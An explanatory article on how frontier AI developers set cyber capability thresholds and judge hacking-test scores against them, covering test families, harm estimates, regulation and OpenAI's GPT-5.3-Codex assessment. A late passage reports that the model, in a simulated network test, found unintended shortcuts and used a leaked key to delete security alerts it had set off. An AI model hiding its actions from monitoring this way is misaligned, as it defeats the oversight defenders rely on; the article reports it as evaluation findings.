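# Judging AI hacking test results against thresholds set in advance

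## What a cyber capability threshold is and what has to be judged

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability, described in words before testing, at which an AI developer says it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models publish these thresholds in policy documents called frontier AI frameworks. The safeguards include filters that block harmful requests, limits on who may use a model, and tighter protection of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy. The developer checks whether a new model has reached a threshold by giving it hacking exercises and scoring the results. Outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own exercises.

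Suppose that a developer's last model solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking test and its new one solves 65% (these figures are invented). Nobody can tell from the two numbers alone whether the increase is alarming, and the answer changes back and forth as the missing facts come in.

How to interpret a score of 65% on a hacking test depends on the threshold, the trigger score and the baseline. The threshold is the capability at which the developer promised stronger safeguards. If that capability is breaking into a well-defended company network unaided, and the test consists of puzzles for university students, a model that scores 65% may be far short of the threshold. The trigger score is the result on this particular test at which the developer said it would start a review or add safeguards. A score of 65% passes a trigger of 60% but not one of 80%. The baseline is whatever the score is compared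 with, and it matters as much. A score of 65% looks modest beside professionals who solve 95%. If a free model that any criminal can already download solves 63%, the score suggests that the new model adds very little to what criminals can already do.

The developer also needs a safety margin between the trigger score and the capability threshold to allow for growth between tests and measurement error. Suppose the trigger is 70%, the developer believes the dangerous ability begins at about 85%, and the latest model scored 65%, up from 40% for the previous one. Another gain of 25 points would take the next model past both levels with no warning in between. There is more reason to expect such a gain if successive models scored 15%, 40% and 65%, which is steady progress, than if they scored 36%, 38%, 40% and 65%, where the last jump breaks the trend.

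Finally, the test conditions may differ. The old model might have had one attempt at each task and the new one two. A model with a 40% chance of solving each task per attempt will, on average, solve 64% of them (1 − 0.6²) if it gets two independent attempts. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller, but the extra attempt could still explain much of the apparent improvement.

### What a cyberattack consists of

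Security professionals describe an attack as a kill chain, a sequence of steps that the attacker has to complete: gathering information about the target (reconnaissance), getting a first foothold (initial access), gaining wider permissions on the machine (privilege escalation), moving to other machines (lateral movement), and finally stealing the data or encrypting the files, preferably without being noticed. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends mapping these steps with established catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' methods, and then looking for the bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers.

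Bottlenecks matter so much because the chances of success at each step of an attack multiply. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write the chance that a whole attack succeeds as P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the chance that one step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. In an invented five-step attack, where four steps have a 90% chance of success and one has a 10% chance, the whole chain succeeds 6.6% of the time. A tool that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to 7.3%, while a tool that lifts the hard step from 10% to 60% raises it to 39%. The calculation is different when an attacker has a choice of routes. Someone who can get in through either a deceptive message or a software flaw fails only if both routes fail. The formula is a simplification, and Anterola and colleagues say that they neglect correlation between stages.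 Still, it shows why a 25-point rise on a test can correspond to almost no increase in the chance of a successful attack or to a large one, depending on which step the tasks exercise.

Much of the testing focuses on software flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the designers never intended, and an exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, who has therefore had no days to fix it. An N-day has already been disclosed and usually has a fix, but systems remain exposed until their owners install it. Attackers can often work from the published description of an N-day, but they have to find a zero-day themselves. The Frontier Model Forum reports that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker.

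Several frameworks also refer to hardened targets, which are systems with the protections a well-defended organisation or product would have, such as up-to-date security patches and two-factor authentication. How much protection makes a target "hardened" is unsettled. The Forum found limited consensus on best practice in security, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model had beaten a hardened system or an ordinary one.

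### Three families of test

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained security puzzle. The model receives ordinary hacking tools and a target with a deliberate weakness, such as a small program, a website or an encrypted file. It succeeds if it recovers a hidden string of text, called the flag. A computer can check the flag instantly, so testers can run many challenges with little effort. But the challenges are artificial, because testers tell the model what to look for, while a real attacker can't be sure there is anything to find. Solutions to some challenges are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

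Vulnerability and exploit benchmarks use real software instead of puzzles. The tester supplies a program that contains a flaw, and the model must find the flaw, trigger it or write a working exploit for it. Developers cite CyberGym and CVE-Bench, both from 2025, as examples. Grading usually requires someone to know the answer already, so most of these flaws are N-days, and success on them is only indirect evidence about zero-days. A fixed set of tasks makes it easy to compare models, but once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them.

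A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an attack of many steps. This kind of test comes closest to the kill chain, since a model that does well at one stage but can't complete the next will get stuck. Anterola and colleagues use results from a 32-step corporate network as the best public proxy for autonomous attack ability, but warn that these results do not directly estimate success in real cybercrime. One reason is that ranges may have no defenders to monitor alarms or disconnect machines that behave suspiciously.

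All three families usually test the model working alone. If the concern is that a novice could use the model for help, the developer instead needs a controlled trial in which some people have the model and others have only search engines and similar tools. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much more an attacker achieves with the model.

### Harm, ability and test scores

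People in this field use the word "threshold" for limits on different things, which causes much confusion. A risk threshold is a limit on harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Older industries have set specific numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

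A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. A trigger score is a number on a test, and the test is an indicator of how close the model is to the capability threshold.

A worked example shows how they differ. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as N × P × h: the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. With invented figures of 10,000 attempts, a 1% success rate and $2 million per success, the harm is $200 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 1.5% would add $100 million a year. A risk threshold is for deciding whether society should accept that extra harm. Whether the model can really help attackers that much is a question of capability, which someone has to infer from evidence such as the 65% on the hacking test.

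If the developer then restricts the model to vetted security firms, and this cuts the added harm to a fifth of what open access would cause, the $100 million becomes $20 million. The model's ability and score stay the same.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds, which limit the estimated risk of harm itself, more principled than capability thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the main basis for a decision. These estimates depend on how many attackers there are, how willing they are and how well society has prepared, none of which a laboratory can measure by testing a model. They therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how abilities could lead to harm to find which ones would exceed that level, and then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. In 2024 they thought companies were skipping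 part of this process by asking whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm and mostly ignoring how likely it was. They also point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

Inferring a model's capability from its test score is difficult because most tests are easier than the real tasks they stand for. A model that fails simple puzzles, after its testers have made a serious effort to get its best performance, is very unlikely to be able to break into a bank, but one that solves them may or may not be able to. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is proven. Google DeepMind's first framework used the same idea. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe,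 2024) described "early warning evaluations", which the company would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

A buffer does not remove the lopsidedness. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biological risk tests it could run quickly. The company could then no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. The same could happen with hacking tests.

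### Why developers commit before the results arrive

If the developer with the 65% result never fixed a trigger score, the people who now have to pick one work for a company that wants to sell the product and may lose customers to a rival if it delays. They can easily find reasons not to worry about the result. They could argue that some of the tasks may have leaked into the training data, that real companies have defenders and the test had none, or that whoever wrote the threshold must have had something harder in mind. Any of these may be true, but a company can search hard for reasons that favour release and stop when it has enough of them.

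Koessler and colleagues see criteria fixed in advance as a way to prevent this sort of motivated reasoning. They also concede that a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to produce a lower estimate of the risk. With hacking tests, the equivalent would be testing half-heartedly.

Commitments also help companies plan. Safeguards take a long time to build, and a company that has said publicly what it will need has a reason to start early. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to develop better filters against misuse for biological and chemical weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, makes the same claim in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of February 2026. Both accounts come from inside the company, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than an outside account would be, but the mechanism is plausible because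 falling short of an announced standard is embarrassing.

A threshold fixed too early, however, may measure the wrong thing. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer warned in 2024 that many of the evaluations then in use might look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. By 2026 he had led the redrafting of Anthropic's policy and had come to think binding commitments were harder to get right than he once believed. He argues that rigid rules can tie safety staff to work that does little for safety, and that they tempt people to meet only the letter of requirements they find unreasonable. The problem is especially serious for hacking, because attack and defence both keep changing and a technique that is advanced today may be routine defensive practice later. Every new model would eventually cross a threshold based on student puzzles, because the test would be out of date.

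This objection is strong against trigger scores but weaker against capability thresholds, because a percentage on one set of tasks goes out of date faster than a description such as "can break into well-defended networks unaided". It also doesn't justify waiting for the result before choosing a new test. A developer can retire an outdated test, and publish its reasons, before it runs the next model. Choosing the replacement after seeing the score would defeat most of the purpose of the commitment.

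### How the practice arose

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was built on conditional promises that stricter safeguards would be in place if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Karnofsky had developed this approach that year with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed within months with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

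The practice spread well beyond those three four days later, when 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to monitor how close its models came to them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. California, New York and the European Union have since taken up parts of the idea and begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

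The proviso about assessment has turned out to be the hard part. In February 2026 Anthropic restructured its policy, in part because capability levels fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Models came close to a threshold, and the tests could not settle whether they had crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the demanding standard that several evaluators with access to the same resources should agree on the verdict. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues found that the companies fell well short of this standard. The companies set thresholds ad hoc and often tied them to internal tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one.

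## Writing the threshold

A threshold is usually a sentence or two in a developer's framework, and thresholds differ more between developers than their shared vocabulary suggests. OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anterola and colleagues reproduce both levels in full. The Google entry follows version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The entries for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the start-up Magic follow the comparison by Jackson, Raman and colleagues in the white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026).

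| Developer and level | What the model must do or cause | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity, with nobody stepping in to help, across "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Not stated |
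| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon, Critical | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft, High | Give a low- to medium-skilled person "meaningful uplift" with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Not stated |
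| Meta, first of three outcomes | Break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, automatically | Black-market prices, or the time needed |
| Magic, Critical | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold (one of several conditions) | The cost without the model |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its scaling policy since February 2026 | – |

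OpenAI has kept its wording since April 2025. It repeated the Critical definition on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November. OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union, and this document sorts cyber ability into three tiers. Tier 1 covers help no better than public resources, or material help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 is close to High but specifies uplift to "small organizations", which High does not mention. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition.

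Google has a single cyber level, with a lower alert threshold that gives early warning. In April 2026 it kept the level's wording but raised the protection it recommends for the model's weights, to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The same revision introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe. Google set these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for hacking. A Google model can therefore become much better at hacking without reaching any published capability level until it poses a risk of severe harm.

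In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the hacking ability it was concerned about as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as those using new chains of zero-day exploits or complex malware. It added that the exact threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category without defining either, though the company still tests for hacking ability. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework names risk tiers for cyber offence. According to Jackson and colleagues, these tiers cover how novel, persistent and automated an attack is, but Anthropic does not explicitly link them to thresholds.

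This gap in Anthropic's policy mattered in April 2026. OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 model as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the same month, completed the whole attack on the 32-step simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues argue that it also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's scaling policy contained no cyber commitment, so any precautions it took because of the model's hacking ability were voluntary.

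Other developers had committed to even less by January 2026. xAI relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying a threshold.

### A limit on ability or a limit on harm

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google's concerns how much extra harm follows. Amazon's is between the two, because it concerns what a person of a certain skill can do with the model's help.

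A model can cross the first kind of threshold but not the second. For example, a model might be able to break into a reasonably hardened company network unaided but use $40,000 of computing on each attempt, while criminals can buy access to the same network for $4,000 (invented prices). On a plain reading, the model has reached High because it automates the whole operation. But hardly any criminal would pay for it, so it adds little harm and stays below Google's level. If the computing later falls to $400 per attempt, the harm may be enormous even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

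Conversely, a model that only writes fraudulent emails can't carry out an attack by itself, but with enough users it could cause billions in losses. Google's sentence leaves it unclear whether a great many small frauds would count as "high impact cyber attacks".

A limit on harm tracks what people care about, and under it the same ability counts for less as defences improve. But as Koessler and colleagues pointed out, whether a model exceeds such a limit depends on attackers and defenders whom a laboratory cannot test. A limit on ability is much easier to test against, but it may require costly safeguards even when attackers gain almost nothing from the model. Anterola and colleagues keep to the order that Koessler and colleagues recommended, using an estimate of harm to decide which ability to test for. This seems the best arrangement available, because the least certain part of the reasoning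 is done openly, before the company has a particular model it wants to release.

Developers who define a threshold by uplift also have to say what they are comparing the model with. Google uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. Amazon compares the model with other public tools, so as those tools improve, the same model offers less uplift and could be above Amazon's threshold one year and below it the next.

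### What evidence the vague words need

To show that a model can exploit "many" systems, an assessor needs a list of systems drawn up before the test. Exploiting ten of twelve systems would be alarming. Exploiting ten of four hundred might still be serious, but readers couldn't tell the two results apart if the report mentioned only the ten. The list also has to cover varied systems of the kind the threshold describes, because results from ten versions of one web server would reveal little about "critical systems" in general. OpenAI's wording doesn't give a number or a share for "many", so the assessor has to set one.

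A threshold that uses the word "hardened" needs a written description of the target's protections, and ideally a record of how long professional testers took to get past them. Meta comes closest to defining the term, giving the example of a network that has every security patch and requires a second proof of identity at login. OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, which leaves the assessor to decide how much protection separates the two levels.

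The evidence for "without human intervention" is a log of everything people did during the run. Someone has to decide beforehand whether choosing the target, restarting a stuck program or pointing out a mistake counts as intervention. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 post announcing that Astra had met the threshold, already uses a looser wording. It explains Critical to mean that the model works "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some of the steps.

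Google's "sufficient uplift" is even harder to assess. The uplift must be sufficient for severe harm, so the phrase has no definite meaning until someone defines how much harm counts as severe. An assessor would then need a controlled trial with a comparison group that has no generative AI, and evidence on how many real attackers are held back by a lack of skill rather than a lack of money, targets or nerve.

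Google attaches no figure to "severe scale". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would total $2 billion but would not meet this threshold, because it applies to each incident separately.

Numbers help only if somebody can measure the quantity. An assessor could test Magic's tenfold reduction by paying experts to look for zero-days with and without the model, then comparing the cost per flaw. Another of Magic's conditions is that a talented computer science student using three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Despite its two exact figures, this condition is close to untestable because nobody can responsibly run the experiment on a working power grid.

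Loose wording can also make a threshold cover too much. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons refers to significantly helping capable groups. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that on a very literal reading many existing models already gave such help, that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but commitments made in advance were supposed to prevent a company from setting aside the plain meaning of its threshold after seeing the model.

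### Putting a number on the harm

Anterola and colleagues try to make thresholds comparable by estimating the harm in dollars. For each type of attack, which they call a pathway, they work out N × P × h (attempts, chance of success, harm per success) for a world with the model and for a world without it, and take the difference. They then multiply by an exposure factor, s, which depends on how the developer releases the model. It is 1 if the public can use the model through an online service, lower if access is restricted, and higher if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy and modify. With the subscript 1 for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it, the formula for one pathway is:

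extra harm = s × [(N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)]

One example, again with invented numbers, is ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals encrypt a firm's files and demand payment. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly harm is $100 million. With the model publicly available, they make 1,200 attempts and 15% succeed. The harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. If publishing the weights doubles the exposure, the extra harm becomes $160 million. If the developer admits only vetted customers, and this cuts exposure to 1% of its level under public access, the extra harm falls to $0.8 million.

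Of the $80 million, $50 million comes from the criminals behind the original 1,000 attempts succeeding more often, and $30 million comes from the 200 new attempts. The paper's general formula covers both, but its published totals include only the harm from new attempts.

The full calculation has ten pathways, ranging from bulk phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the results are:

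| How the developer releases the model | Extra harm per year | If the starting figure is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public online service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

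Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. On the central estimate, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to get below that amount (1 ÷ 67.9). To prove it had done so, the developer would need audited figures, such as how often its identity checks admit impostors and how often users get round its filters.

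The paper repeatedly warns that its inputs are the authors' own starting assumptions, which still need evidence, and that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation. The warning is justified, because the authors chose the values for the ten pathways so that they would add up to $500 billion. They cite no source for the exposure factors, which determine whether vetted access is safe enough. They also leave out any benefit from defenders using AI themselves.

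Much of the harm estimate is unsettled. For example, the authors assume that 60% of the new ransomware attempts against large companies succeed, because Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack 6 times out of 10. Their own step-by-step estimate is 8.4%, and they don't resolve the difference. Using the lower figure would cut the extra harm on that pathway from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

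A bigger problem with setting a threshold this way is that most of the total does not depend on advanced hacking ability. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion of the $67.9 billion, through phishing, simple malware and other crimes that need little skill. If the limit were $1 billion, models would have crossed it long before they could do what OpenAI's High threshold describes.

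The finding on public release is more robust, since the central estimate would have to be 68 times too high before it fell below $1 billion. But the estimate is a yearly total, made up mostly of small crimes, while California's $1 billion refers to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. Their proposed threshold would require safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack under fixed conditions, and they would keep this rule even if the harm estimates changed.

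Jackson and colleagues prefer a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each link carries probabilities. New evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the others. In an invented example, assessors think there is a 30% chance that a model can write convincing phishing messages. Models with that ability pass a certain test 90% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time. If this model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 66% (0.27 ÷ 0.41). If attacks succeed 12% of the time with the ability and 5% without it, the network then raises the expected success rate from 7.1% to 9.6%. A test result can therefore inform an estimate of harm even when it isn't conclusive.

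A network shows more of the uncertainty than the expected-harm calculation does, and it can represent how one crime leads to another. Anterola and colleagues add up their pathways as if they were separate, although stolen passwords often lead to ransomware, and they suggest a similar diagram for a more mature model. But every link in a network requires probabilities, and experts have to guess them where data are missing. Jackson and colleagues work through a phishing case to demonstrate the method and do not propose a definitive threshold. Both methods are more useful for exposing the assumptions behind a threshold than for calculating where to set it.

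### What binds a developer to its wording

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives these documents some legal force. But Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, and the developer decides what goes into that framework. New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk similarly, as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date.

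The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the safety and security framework that the code calls for, so outsiders do not see the full framework.

OpenAI has also designated this document, rather than the *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under the Californian law. It says the *Preparedness Framework* covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. California may therefore find it easiest to enforce the three tiers and a promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It is less clear how far the High and Critical commitments legally bind OpenAI.

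A law of this kind can give developers a reason to write vague thresholds. A developer that promises safeguards at "sufficient uplift" can nearly always argue that the uplift was insufficient. If it instead promises them once a model completes a named test, anyone with the result can see whether it broke the promise. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a shared minimum threshold would need an oversight body with the power to compel audits and impose consequences, and that no existing instrument provides one. They see the EU code or a successor to SB 53 as possible routes. In the meantime, the incident reports that both jurisdictions require could replace some of the guesses in the researchers' model.

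### Outside checks and the case for discretion

Published comparisons of the frameworks only partly show how good they are. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review of twelve policies, which found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and accountability mechanisms in all twelve. Such a count includes any written promise, whether or not anyone can check it. Jackson and colleagues looked more closely at the cyber thresholds and found that they typically weren't based on specific accounts of who would attack whom, and how.

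The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is blunter. It describes the April 2025 version as not "much of a commitment", with almost nothing about the tests and no settled response to Critical capabilities. The last criticism is somewhat weaker now, because in August 2026 OpenAI announced stricter security controls for Astra and paused internal work that did not meet them. The criticism about the tests still applies to the framework. To learn what OpenAI measured, outsiders have to look in the report that accompanies each model, which OpenAI publishes after it has chosen the tests and seen the scores.

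Anterola and colleagues worry most about competition. When nobody can compare two thresholds, a company with a weak one can claim to be as careful as its rivals, and the rivals come under pressure to weaken theirs.

Developers give reasons for leaving room for judgment. OpenAI argues that a high score does not prove a dangerous ability, so it makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A rule that required proof would have prevented this. Google says that the science is still developing, that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier.

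These are good arguments for discretion in judging evidence. Google also keeps discretion over what happens after a model reaches the threshold. It may judge the remaining risk acceptable partly because other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, so its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single company, and Google notes that its precautions protect society only if all relevant developers take similar ones. But if three companies each reason this way about the other two, all three can release a dangerous model.

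OpenAI's own review process does not provide an outside check either. On 18 November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Four days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would share, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He conceded that perplexity does not translate directly into ability at particular tasks and that developers use different data to measure it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The outlet found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

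## Choosing the tests and the scores that trigger action

No single exercise can show whether a model meets OpenAI's High threshold, so the company has to break the definition into parts it can test. It works out which skills a severe attack requires, finds a test for each skill and sets a trigger score on each test. It also has to decide whether a model must reach all the trigger scores or only one. Each of these choices can change the verdict, even if the threshold and the model stay the same.

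The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting with the worst outcomes and working backwards. A developer might study past disasters caused by malicious programs that spread from machine to machine, such as the Morris Worm or NotPetya, and then write scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws they exploit and the stages of the attack. It then chooses tests that target the bottlenecks in those attacks.

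OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, shows the whole process. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company launched as High in cybersecurity.

### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the model, explains how the company chose tests to fit the definition. A model counts as High if it can automate either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. OpenAI analysed past incidents in which attackers had caused severe harm in one of these two ways. It found that every incident had required the same three skills, and it paired each skill with a test.

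| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional-level CTF challenges from public sources | Solved at least once in 12 attempts | Isolated puzzles with a scripted solution |
| Operating consistently, to attack at scale or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, with real flaws in web applications | Success rate on single attempts, over three runs | Covers only web applications |
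| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, with 15 scenarios in simulated networks | Solved at least once in 16 attempts | Less defence and fewer distractions than a real network |

For the CTF set, an in-house expert judged which challenges needed professional skill. OpenAI kept only those whose solutions link at least two steps and can't be copied from a textbook. In CVE-Bench, the model gets a general description of its task but isn't given the source code or a description of the flaw, so it has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble with the rest. In the Cyber Range, the model gets an abstract goal and has to plan, exploit weaknesses of the kind found in real networks and link the steps together.

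CVE-Bench is a reasonable test of consistency even though OpenAI's own experts consider the flaws it includes relatively straightforward, because an attacker who often fails at straightforward steps spends more money and gives defenders more chances to notice. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack chain succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each step. By that method, a model with an 87% chance of exploiting each flaw would get through five in a row about 50% of the time, and a model with a 90% chance would do so 59% of the time.

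Some of the tests only loosely match the abilities they are meant to measure. The CTF challenges and the Cyber Range both credit a model for one success in many attempts, so neither score measures how reliably the model succeeds. CVE-Bench is the only direct measure of consistency, but it uses flaws in web applications, which OpenAI concedes matter less to attackers' operations than flaws in operating systems. OpenAI has also relabeled the Cyber Range, listing it in December 2025 as a test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and two months later as a test of end-to-end operations.

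### What changed between December and February

OpenAI had used the same three skills and tests for the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published in December, concluded that the model did not reach High.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF challenges | Same score | Same score |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, all 15 scenarios | 8 solved (53%) | 12 solved (80%) |
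| Cyber Range, the 11 scenarios used in December | 8 solved | 10 solved |
| Verdict | Below High | Treated as High |

The CTF result did not change, and the gain on CVE-Bench was tiny. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times per model, so three percentage points is about three more successes out of 102 runs.

The Cyber Range score rose much more, from 53% to 80%, but OpenAI had also changed the scenarios. It added four in February, of which GPT-5.2-Codex solved none and GPT-5.3-Codex solved two. It also repaired an old scenario called Leaked Token, which GPT-5.2-Codex had solved in December by a route that the designers hadn't intended. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version. (The February report's text credits the earlier success to a different model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its table does not.) On the other 10 December scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 7 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved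 all 10.

Two of those three gains were not new for OpenAI, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already solved the same scenarios. The stronger evidence comes from three scenarios that none of the earlier models in the comparison had solved:

- In Medium Command and Control, the model had to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, which takes long stretches of trial and error.
- In Binary Exploitation, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how the program functioned and then attack the server. Earlier models managed this only when the testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.
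- In Firewall Evasion, it had to use a flaw disclosed in 2025. OpenAI had meant to let models look the flaw up online, but GPT-5.3-Codex found it without web access by probing the service.

GPT-5.3-Codex also found two shortcuts through a logging service that exposed secrets. In one scenario, it used a leaked key to delete the security alerts it had set off. OpenAI closed both shortcuts and tested again. The model then solved one scenario as intended but not the other, EDR Evasion, which OpenAI recorded as a failure. This scoring is fair for the intended skill, but it may understate the danger, since real networks have leaky logging services too.

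Adding scenarios to a test changes what a percentage score means. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine scenarios in both versions of the range, which gave it 82% in December and 60% in February. It would have reached a hypothetical trigger score of 80% on the old version but fallen 20 points short on the new one. A developer that revises a test therefore has to reset the trigger score, and outsiders can follow the change only if the developer publishes both the old and new trigger scores.

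### Why the verdict changed

OpenAI has three trigger scores, which it calls canary thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, but the cyber assessment doesn't give a number for any of them.

The two reports do allow a good guess about the CVE-Bench threshold. In December OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex's performance on CVE-Bench was strong but below the threshold, and in February GPT-5.3-Codex passed it. If OpenAI didn't change the threshold between the reports, it is above 87% and no higher than 90%. The two models had the same CTF score, so GPT-5.2-Codex had presumably already passed the CTF threshold. OpenAI did not disclose whether it had also passed the Cyber Range threshold.

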